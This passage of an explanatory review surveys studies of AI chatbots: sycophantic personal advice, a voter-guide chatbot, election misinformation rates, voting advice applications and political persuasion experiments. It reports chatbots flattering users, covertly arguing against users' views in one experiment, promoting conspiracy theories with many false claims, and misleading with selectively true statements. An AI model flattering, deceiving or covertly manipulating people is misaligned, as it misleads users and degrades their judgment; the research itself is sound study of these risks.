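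Missing information can't be the whole explanation, since the moral tasks showed depolarization too. But those tasks concerned strangers and decisions people had yet to make, so nobody had to admit to having treated a friend badly. Nora has already acted, and a reply in her favour protects her opinion of herself. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity or self-image is at stake, and they cite the research on personal conflicts as a sign of this. Their conclusion that AI advice tends to improve judgment is therefore reasonable for tax and investment questions but more speculative for personal conflicts.

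In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much to donate after talking to an AI, talking to another person or getting no advice. They rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also as more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the groups. This is a small piece of evidence, consistent with the view that a few minutes with a chatbot need not change a moral decision about money. However, the average could also stay the same if the chatbot encouraged generous people to give more and reluctant people to give less.

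### Whether users want flattery

The studies also seem to conflict over what users like. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality than critical ones. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again. The researchers conclude that companies have little reason to reduce the flattery, because it brings users back even though it does harm.

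Conlon and Schwardmann's participants very slightly preferred the less sycophantic chatbot. On five-point scales, they rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful than the ordinary one and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again, though this difference was only marginally significant.

People may dislike criticism without wanting much more praise than an ordinary chatbot already gives them. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested this more directly by comparing four versions of one model. One put accuracy before agreement, one had no special instructions, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. About 200 people discussed policy questions with one version, and another 198 used one for feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and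 less satisfying than the other three, but did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one.

The accuracy-first version was also much less likely to abandon a correct answer when challenged. When the researchers repeatedly challenged it on factual questions, it was right 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for the ordinary version and 8.7 percent for the most sycophantic one. Users rated the accuracy-first version lowest, even though they had the most reason to trust it. But each study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a modest preference for extra flattery.

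One result appears to go the other way. In a study of 500 people, 54.6 percent chose a sycophantic chatbot over a neutral and a challenging one after trying all three (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*). But the researchers had used a second round of processing to remove any validating language from the neutral chatbot, so it was probably colder than the chatbots people normally use. Those who picked the sycophantic chatbot tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful. Nora might return to a flattering chatbot for the same reason, even if she suspected that it was too kind to her.

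Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of replies, so people's preference for agreement could make chatbots sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of such ratings and found the link weaker than many assume. The replies people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Training on ratings can still teach some flattery, but developers have some control over the result.

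Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their study to 54 other models and found that every one favoured the user's leaning on average, and that this tendency had not increased significantly since 2024. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that the rate of sycophancy in relationship advice halved between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Willison (2026) quotes the company's figures for real conversations in which people sought personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9 percent of these conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Anthropic was assessing its own product by its own definition, so these rates aren't comparable with Cheng and colleagues' 51 percent. They do suggest that flattery is most common on subjects where nobody can look up the answer.

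Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment asked for AI more often on tasks with a correct answer than on moral ones, so they did not seek it out where it was most likely to mislead them. Frequent AI users, who might have grown used to flattery, moved away from their leanings more than other participants did. However, participants were choosing which assigned tasks to discuss with a chatbot, and someone who is upset with a friend may choose differently.

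### Warnings and longer use

Telling people about sycophancy is an easy remedy, and lawmakers in some US states have considered requiring warning labels on chatbots. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested labels on 2,610 people who discussed a real conflict with a flattering chatbot. Each participant saw no label, a banner identifying the chatbot as AI, a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that warning plus a sentence about the harm this can do to relationships.

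The two explicit warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot's integrity by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and made it seem less objective. They did not reliably change how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. People's sense of being right fell by an estimated 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. But the confidence intervals extend to about 0.2, beyond the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth caring about, so a modest benefit remains possible. Nora may accept that chatbots flatter people in general and still believe that this one was right about Beth.

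The three-week study by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues comes closer to how people use chatbots over time. It assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with others, and their intellectual humility, roughly a person's readiness to accept that they might be wrong, did not differ detectably.

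The same researchers ran an additional experiment in which 1,099 people discussed a conflict with a chatbot once. Compared with a neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This somewhat supports the idea that criticism produced part of the difference Cheng and colleagues found. The evidence is limited because the questions were different and people may have taken the neutral chatbot's restraint for agreement.

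All these outcomes are ratings or decisions that people gave to researchers, mostly within minutes of the conversation. Cheng and colleagues recorded whether people meant to apologise, not whether they did. Conlon and Schwardmann observed real choices but did not ask participants a month later whether they still agreed with them. People may also act on AI advice in their own lives. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. Following the advice does not show that they were later glad of it, or had good reason to be.

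The largest gap is that no researcher asked Beth what happened, so none could tell whether Nora's account was fair or whether Beth would have welcomed an apology. Naveed and Fain partly addressed this problem by giving the chatbots they tested two descriptions of the same conflict, one from each side, and counting how often a chatbot told both people they had done nothing wrong. An experiment could study real pairs of friends who had quarrelled. Both friends would describe the quarrel to the same kind of chatbot, or use no chatbot, and a month later the researchers would ask each of them whether anyone had apologised and whether they were speaking again.

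## Chatbots as a source of information for voters

A chatbot that answers questions about a ballot measure can work from the official text, whereas Nora's chatbot had only her account of the weekend. Researchers can also use the official text to check what people learned.

### A chatbot limited to the voter guide

California sends voters an official guide to the measures on the ballot. The 2024 edition was 144 pages, with four or five pages on each measure, including an impartial analysis and arguments from both sides. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested whether a chatbot could make the guide easier to use. Most of their participants had received the guide, but only 44 percent found it clear.

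In October 2024 they recruited 1,463 California voters and assigned each one of three measures. One would have raised the minimum wage to $18 an hour, another increased penalties for some drug and theft crimes, and the third would have let cities extend rent control to newer buildings and single-family homes. Half the participants got the guide's pages on their measure, and the rest got BallotBot, which ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The chatbot looked up passages in the guide before answering and told users when it could not find an answer there.

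Participants then took a five-question quiz with the guide or chatbot open on the screen and earned 20 cents for each correct answer. Two questions were basic, with answers on the first page or two of the guide's text on the measure. The other three were in-depth (for example, what fraction of Californians already lived in places with local rent control). Participants also rated how certain they were of each answer. In the table, the BallotBot figures are the guide group's averages plus the estimated effect of using the chatbot.

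| Measure | Voter guide | BallotBot |
|---|---|---|
| Basic questions answered correctly | 82.1% | 81.2% |
| In-depth questions answered correctly | 75.7% | 89.4% |
| Time per basic question | 52.6 seconds | 58.1 seconds |
| Time per in-depth question | 67.6 seconds | 60.8 seconds |
| Highly certain of a wrong in-depth answer | 24.8% | 11.2% |
| Time spent on a question of one's own | 24.7 seconds | 44.5 seconds |
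| Opened information on another measure | 6.8% | 11.6% |

BallotBot cut errors on in-depth questions by more than half but made no detectable difference on basic ones, which makes sense because most people can find a fact on the first page without help. Of the 6,805 messages participants sent to BallotBot, 2,376 were quiz questions they had pasted in, so the scores partly measure how well the chatbot could answer the quiz and don't show how much people understood.

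Ash and colleagues also conclude that BallotBot made people better at judging their own performance, since its users were less often sure of a wrong answer. A simpler explanation is that they gave fewer wrong answers. Errors and confident errors both fell by a little over half, while average confidence hardly changed, so people who got a question wrong with BallotBot were apparently about as sure of themselves as people who got it wrong with the guide.

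The evidence of greater curiosity is mixed too. Before the quiz, participants wrote down questions whose answers would help them decide how to vote. Afterwards they could look for the answers, without pay. BallotBot users spent 80 percent longer looking, but were no more likely to say they had found an answer. The extra time could reflect interest, or just the work of typing questions and reading replies. The clicks on other ballot measures are better evidence of curiosity, because those participants had finished the survey and had nothing to gain by reading on.

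The researchers also asked people how much they would want to be paid to answer one more question. BallotBot did not change the average, which was about 45 cents. Among people who knew little about their measure and had seen their quiz scores, it lowered the amount by about 6 cents. A chatbot may therefore make learning feel like less of a burden to the voters who need it most, provided they can see that it helps them.

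### One week later

About a week after the first survey, 1,169 of the participants took another quiz without the guide or the chatbot. Both groups answered about 66 percent of the questions correctly. The margin of error rules out a lasting gain from BallotBot of much more than 3 percentage points. The difference in confident errors had disappeared as well.

Participants also explained in writing how they planned to vote. GPT-4 rated each explanation from 1 to 10 for how well it justified the decision, how clear it was and how well it used evidence. The guide group averaged 4.96 and the BallotBot group averaged 0.17 lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Two people who rated a sample of the explanations agreed with GPT-4 nearly as well as they agreed with each other. The ratings are a rough measure of good judgment because the instructions were to rate how persuasive an explanation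 was, and a persuasive explanation can ignore people on the other side.

Participants could keep using their source between the two surveys, and roughly one in seven did. Guide users who went back wrote explanations that scored 0.83 points higher than those of guide users who didn't. BallotBot users who went back scored 9 percentage points higher on the second quiz than those who didn't, but their explanations were not significantly better.

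These correlations are among people who chose to go back, so they do not show that reading teaches people to reason while a chatbot teaches them only facts. Someone who rereads an official guide in her own time may already have been better at explaining her votes. People who returned to BallotBot also differed from those who did not. They were older, for example, and 4 percent were Republicans, compared with 18 percent of the others. The gap between the two correlations is also small enough to be due to chance.

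The gains may have faded because many participants had used BallotBot to look things up, not to learn them. *Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) analysed 397 political conversations in which a chatbot acted as a tutor and did not give final answers. Fuller explanations were linked to gains in knowledge only through users' own mental effort, which the researchers estimated from signs of reasoning and doubt in what users typed. Fuller explanations were also linked to greater confidence, but mental effort did not fully explain that link. The study did not vary the explanations at random, so it can't show that they caused either change. If they did, a voter who reads a full explanation passively may become more confident without learning more.

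### Chatbots compared with web search

A voter who doesn't ask a chatbot is more likely to search the web than to read a 144-page guide. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with web search in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. They did the study for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI.

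A survey of 2,499 eligible voters just after the UK general election of July 2024 found that 32 percent of chatbot users, or 13 percent of all eligible voters, had used a chatbot to research politics or current affairs before the election. When asked where they had got political information over the previous four weeks, only 9 percent of people named chatbots, compared with 54 percent for television. The 13 and 9 percent figures probably differ because they come from different questions.

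The researchers then ran trials with 2,858 people. In the main comparison, 1,147 participants rated how much they agreed with true and false claims about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each researched two of the topics using either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) and rated the claims again.

Researching a topic made people believe true claims more and false claims less, and chatbots worked about as well as search engines. In the statistical model, the effect of research was 0.26. Using a chatbot instead of a search engine raised this by 0.02, with a 95 percent interval from −0.09 to 0.13. This is good evidence that chatbots didn't leave people misinformed, but weaker evidence that they were exactly as good as search, because they could have been anywhere from about a third less effective to 50 percent more effective.

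People using chatbots finished in 17.9 minutes on average, compared with 19.8 minutes for people using search. In the remaining trials, telling GPT-4o to flatter users or argue for a side did not detectably change which claims people believed. This is compatible with the finding by Rathje and colleagues that sycophantic chatbots make attitudes more extreme, because people can get the facts right and still become more extreme in their opinions.

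In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey found much the same in two experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety, using nationally representative US samples. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people who had no help, but not substantially more than people who used Google.

Chatbots seem to help most when the alternative is hard to use. BallotBot had a clear advantage over a long document, but web search already finds the relevant passage, so a chatbot mainly saves people a little time. The comparison with web search is also becoming outdated, because the chatbots in the UK trials mostly could not search the web. Newer ones can, and many search engines now put an AI-written summary above their results.

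### Errors before the 2026 midterms

BallotBot had one vetted document to work from, whereas most voters who ask a chatbot for facts use a general one.

The largest test before the November 2026 midterms found that chatbots often got facts about voting wrong. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), a report by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, covers 151,872 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The nonprofit's researchers copied their questions word for word from popular Google searches. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote contained at least one wrong or outdated claim. In 5.9 percent, the errors could have had serious consequences, such as a voter missing a deadline or going to the polls on the wrong day.

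Accuracy varied more between chatbots than between questions. One in three of Claude's answers to questions about voting was wrong or out of date, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Questions asked in Spanish got a refusal, an error message or no answer 32 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English.

Other tests produced very different error rates. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, in which most answers about when, where and how to vote, and who was eligible, were accurate about 92 to 95 percent of the time. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a test by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36 percent of answers to election questions contained at least one factual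 error. This measure penalises long answers, which have more chances to include an error. The tests also used different questions and chatbots, so none of these rates applies to chatbots in general.

The error rates are also hard to judge without knowing how voters would do on their own. In the BallotBot experiment, people got 18 percent of the basic questions wrong even with the official guide. A chatbot that is wrong 14 percent of the time might still be an improvement for some voters, although the questions were too different for a direct comparison. However, a mistake about the election date can keep someone from voting at all, which is worse than misreading the arguments over a minimum wage and still being able to cast a reasonable vote.

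Voters can protect themselves from wrong dates by checking their state's election website. The States United Democracy Center tested nearly 1,000 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI and found that they had become more accurate but pointed people to those sites less than half the time.

### Voting advice applications

Long before chatbots, millions of Europeans were using voting advice applications, online questionnaires that ask voters for their opinions on a series of policies and rank the parties by how closely they agree. Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues report in *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?* that more than half of voters in the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden used one before recent elections.

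Because voting advice applications are so widely used, they offer the best available record of what personalised political information does over a whole campaign. Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz, in *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications*, combined 22 studies with 73,673 participants. Users had 1.87 times the odds of non-users of reporting that they voted. If 70 percent of non-users reported voting, about 81 percent of users would. The odds ratio for effects on vote choice was 1.44. The correlation with knowledge was weak, at 0.09, and its margin of error just included zero.

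Most of the apparent effect of voting advice applications on turnout is probably not real. People interested in politics are more likely both to use these tools and to vote, and the effects shrink or disappear in field experiments. Swiss cantons got one such application, smartvote, at different times. *Do Voting Advice Applications Change Political Behavior?* (2021) used those differences and found no effect on turnout, although voters split their ballots between parties more often.

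*Quality Not Quantity* (Frese, Hix and Lachat, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind, with 6,501 people in Germany, Italy and France before the 2024 European Parliament election. The researchers invited half of them to use an application, and about 40 percent of those invited did. The invitation had no detectable effect on whether people voted, whether they switched parties or how much they knew a few weeks later.

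They did find an effect on which party people chose. Coming first on a user's list raised a party's chance of getting that user's vote by 2 to 6 percentage points. The researchers estimated this by comparing parties that narrowly came first with parties that narrowly missed. For example, a user might agree with one party on 71 percent of the questions and with another on 70 percent, so the two suit her almost equally well.

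The jump at the line looks mainly like deference to a ranking, since a party that agrees with the user on one more question in a hundred is hardly a better choice. Frese and colleagues instead take it as a sign that the applications help people make better-informed choices. Howell would call such deference derivative, since the values are the user's own. Following the ranking could still improve votes when one party is a much better match than the others, but a comparison of near-ties can't show that.

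Germann and colleagues have stronger evidence that users learn something. They studied more than 3,000 British voters around the 2024 general election. The treatment group had to complete the voting advice application to finish the survey. The researchers recorded the advice this group received and calculated what the control group would have been told. Users' beliefs about how close they were to each party moved towards the application's results, and so did their party preferences. Both effects weakened over time but were still substantial after the election. The advice also influenced how undecided voters voted, but it did not change turnout.

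The study also suggests why earlier experiments found little effect. Many counted how many people switched parties, but an application can also confirm a voter's existing choice, and the two effects can cancel out. When Germann and colleagues counted switches in their own data, they found no effect either. However, the study measures knowledge as agreement with the application's own scoring, so if its designers chose the wrong policies or misjudged a party's position, users would have learned the mistake.

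A chatbot could explain the policies in addition to scoring the answers. *In pursuit of informed voters* (2026) tested applications with a built-in chatbot in three Dutch experiments with 93, 144 and 159 people. It found that the chatbot made people less likely to give noncommittal answers to the policy questions and made them feel they knew more, but they did no better on factual questions and were no more inclined to vote. People looked up more information with clickable explanations than with the chatbot, and rated the two tools about the same.

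Zhu, Hartland and colleagues (2025), in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, replaced the questionnaire with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Before the 2024 European election, 331 people in Germany spent a median of ten minutes with the chatbot, which answered their questions and then went through policy statements with them. Many found it clear and informative, and people with less education were more likely to feel informed. Some participants said it had made them reflect on their views without changing them, and many distrusted it because it did not name its sources. The study had no comparison group and relied on participants' own reports of what they had learned, which the Dutch experiments suggest are unreliable.

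### Votes after better information

Ash and colleagues contacted their participants again after the election, and 913 replied. Among those who had used the guide, 85 percent said they had voted on their assigned measure, as did almost the same share of BallotBot users. BallotBot users were 1 percentage point more likely than guide users to say they had voted yes on the minimum wage, 8.6 points more likely on rent control and 9 points more likely on criminal penalties.

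None of these differences was statistically significant, but BallotBot may still have changed votes. Only 218 to 262 people answered about each measure. For rent control, the true effect could plausibly be anything from 5 points fewer yes votes to 22 points more, and a 22-point increase would be enough to decide many referendums.

In the UK trials, people agreed more with progressive statements about a topic, and less with conservative ones, after researching it. Search engines produced the same shift as chatbots, so a political slant specific to chatbots is unlikely to explain it. The facts may have favoured progressive positions on those four topics, or the material people found may have been slanted towards them. The trials can't show whether people changed their minds for good reasons or absorbed the slant of their sources.

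## Chatbots built to persuade on political questions

BallotBot's designers wanted it to inform voters, but a campaign could instruct the same model to talk people out of supporting rent control. Some US campaigns tried AI texting before the 2026 midterms to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). In experiments, chatbots instructed to persuade have changed people's minds more than campaign advertisements or skilled human persuaders did. It is much less clear that the people they persuade judge better afterwards.

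### The standard experiment

Most of these experiments follow the same steps. A participant rates her agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, chats with a model instructed to argue for the statement, and then rates her agreement again. A control group gives the same two ratings without a persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

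Suppose both groups start at an average of 40, and the persuaded group ends at 52 and the control group at 42. The effect is 10 points, the persuaded group's 12-point rise minus the 2-point rise in the control group. Everyone could have moved a little or a few people a lot, so a 10-point effect doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides. Some researchers instead report the increase in the percentage of people who support a policy, which can't be compared directly with points on a rating scale.

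Neither measure distinguishes learning from being misled. A participant who learned an important fact and one who believed an invented statistic could both move 10 points.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study of this kind is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). It covered 76,977 responses from UK adults who discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. The typical version of the chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points, and about 40 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

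The researchers tested which features made a chatbot more persuasive. Size had some effect, as models trained with ten times as much computing power were 1.6 points more persuasive. Post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from general text, had a larger effect and raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent. In the most successful method, a second model predicted how much each of at least twelve possible replies would change the listener's mind, and the chatbot sent the one predicted to change it most. This made a small, freely available Llama model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a group with little money could probably build a similarly persuasive chatbot.

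Telling the model to supply facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible (10.6 against 8.3 points). Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens at length and trades personal stories. Giving the model information about the listener added less than half a point, which is evidence against the common fear that AI will persuade people mainly by exploiting their personal data.

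The best predictor of a chatbot's persuasive effect was the number of checkable claims it made. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. However, the most persuasive versions also tended to be the least accurate. When instructed to use facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, 62 percent of them accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, 78 percent of them accurate. That is roughly 16 accurate and 10 inaccurate claims per conversation when it was told to use facts, compared with at most 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate claims otherwise.

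Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a chatbot combining all the most effective features would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who started out opposed. 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

This doesn't show that falsehoods persuade better than truths. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive. That was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But the number of inaccurate claims didn't predict persuasion either once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Perhaps a model that has to produce 25 claims in nine minutes runs out of accurate ones.

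Instructing a model to use facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same instruction to newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people in total. In the first, it made little difference overall, and GPT-4.1's effect fell from 17 to 13 percentage points. The chatbots were still more persuasive than real campaign advertising. They raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for a video advertisement. Part of this advantage may come from having more of people's time, since the video lasted a minute at most and the typical chatbot wrote about 600 words.

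Researchers disagree about how much conversation adds to AI's persuasiveness. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that neither interaction nor targeting made AI much more persuasive than a single generic message. In the larger UK study, GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. Opinions of candidates seem harder to change than opinions of policies. PsyPost describes US trials by Lin and colleagues in which a six-minute chat shifted support for a presidential candidate by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale. Most voters had probably heard far more about the candidates than about the policies in the other studies.

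### Against debaters and canvassers

Advertisements can't respond to the people they are trying to persuade, so a fairer test compares AI with skilled people, such as debaters and canvassers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people, who weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI. Most of the conversations were about ten UK policies. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen these policies because they expected to argue them best, and had about eight paid hours to prepare. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations at work.

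| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers then tried to close the gap in two ways. First, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They made about 50% more claims than before but did not become significantly more persuasive, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

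The second attempt was to slow the AI down. Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI had produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7 either way. The AI also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37 to 12.

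The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it says and how fast, since it argued no better than the debaters when it had to write like them. The researchers limited speed and length together, so the test can't separate their effects. The canvassers also had to work in text, without their voices or faces, and nobody could paste in prepared answers.

A chatbot that makes 37 claims in a conversation of typical length (14 minutes) presents a new one about every 23 seconds. Few people could check claims at that rate, and participants apparently couldn't sense which were wrong. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that their conversation partner had lied or made things up. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

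The AI could change behaviour as well as opinions. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

Most of the effect faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment got a second bonus after about four and a half months, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

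### From paid surveys to ordinary use

All these participants had agreed to a paid political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

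Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. On a finer scale the gap is smaller but still large, at 0.034 versus 0.36 standard deviations. The covert chatbot could argue only when its subject came up, so the small effect may reflect a lack of opportunities as much as people's resistance to its arguments.

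Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, use a distinction from political science that explains much of this gap. To be persuaded, a person must first receive a message and then accept it. Survey experiments ensure that participants receive the message and measure whether they accept it. If a conversation raised support for a policy by 21 points among voters who finished it, but only one voter in fifty did, support among all voters would rise by about 0.4 points.

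Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that there is no evidence of strong AI persuasion in the real world, even though every campaign has access to the technology. This is a good reason not to treat the laboratory figures as forecasts. But a shift of one or two points would be hard to notice in an election result, and it could decide a close referendum if the maker of a popular chatbot shifted millions of users at once.

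### Conspiracy theories, for and against

Conspiracy theories are a clearer test of judgment than policy questions because most of them are false. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. A GPT-4 model then argued against those reasons. Participants' belief in the theories fell substantially, which surprised researchers who thought such beliefs met psychological needs and hardly depended on evidence.

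Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the experiment and removed possible causes one at a time. With the usual instructions, average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6 on a 100-point scale. When the model had to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Halving the length of its replies, presenting the exchange as a debate, and warning people that it would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. In a second study, belief fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 among people who talked to an AI about something else, such as cats and dogs.

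This is about as close as persuasion research comes to showing better judgment. People who held a belief that was probably false moved away from it when given evidence, but much less when given stories and sympathy. Most did not give it up, however. In the second study, 23 percent of those who had leaned towards believing their theory ended up leaning the other way.

Facts may not fully explain why AI conversations reduce belief in conspiracy theories. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that these conversations also worked for theories about very recent events, such as the first assassination attempt on Donald Trump, when there was little corrective evidence to cite. People who discussed that attempt with the AI were also less receptive to conspiracy theories about the second one, so some may have become more cautious about such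 theories in general.

The same method can spread false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued either for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale and the share of the chatbot's claims that were false when it argued for the theory.

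| Chatbot | Argued for the theory | Argued against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the models were about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. In the first two studies, participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them, and considered the chatbot no more biased when it promoted a theory than when it debunked one. GPT-5.2, however, usually argued against a theory when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points.

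Instructing the model to be accurate cut its effect when promoting the theory by roughly two-thirds and left its debunking about as effective as before. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory. When it did, it still had 64 percent of the standard model's effect, because it could mislead people with true statements. For example, it might mention a real government cover-up and let the listener draw the wrong conclusion about a different event. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, and it is hard to prevent because every sentence would pass a fact-check.

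Truth seems to matter more when chatbots argue about conspiracy theories than when they argue about ordinary politics, where telling them to make up information did not make them more persuasive. This is probably because both sides of a dispute over the minimum wage can cite many true facts, while few true facts support the claim that the moon landing was faked.

Two results were encouraging. When a second conversation told people that the chatbot had misled them and corrected its false claims, their belief in the theory fell below its starting level. People were also more careful in public than in private. After debunking, the proportion who said they would share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points, while promotion raised it by 9 at most. But the posts were mock-ups, and the correction came straight after the deception, whereas outside an experiment it may come weeks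 later or never.

### When one side selects the facts

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A chatbot that states only true facts that favor its side doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the listener can inspect the reasons it gives but not the ones it leaves out.

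Suppose there are 40 true and relevant facts about a rent cap, 20 in its favour and 20 against, all equally important. A landlords' association runs a chatbot that tells a voter the 20 against. If she takes them for a random selection, she would reasonably conclude that the evidence is overwhelmingly against the cap, because 20 facts drawn at random from an evenly split pool of 40 would all count against it only about once in 138 billion tries. But a chatbot instructed to oppose the cap would have given her the same 20 facts whether there were 5, 20 or 50 in its favour. So although she has learned 20 facts about rent control, she should infer almost nothing from them about which side has the better case.

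By this reasoning, selecting evidence does little harm when nearly all the good evidence is on one side, as with most conspiracy theories, because an honest debunker and a slanted one would say much the same things. On a disputed policy, the slant can produce most of the persuasive effect. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, chatbots argued against whatever view each participant held and persuaded people in both directions. If one position on the minimum wage is better than the other, some of those people moved away from the better one.

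Argyle and colleagues found that persuasive messages arguing for the other side moderated some people's attitudes, but had weaker and inconsistent effects on their regard for political opponents.

The best defence of one-sided persuasion is that voters already hear little else. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out in their 2026 study, much ordinary advocacy is selective or misleading, so an AI conversation should be compared with whatever it replaces. A voter who would otherwise have seen only a slogan on a leaflet may be better off with 20 true facts from the landlords' chatbot, especially if a tenants' chatbot gives her another 20 the next day. This defence depends on both sides reaching her with similar skill, so it is weaker if one side has a better model or more money to get people talking to its chatbot.

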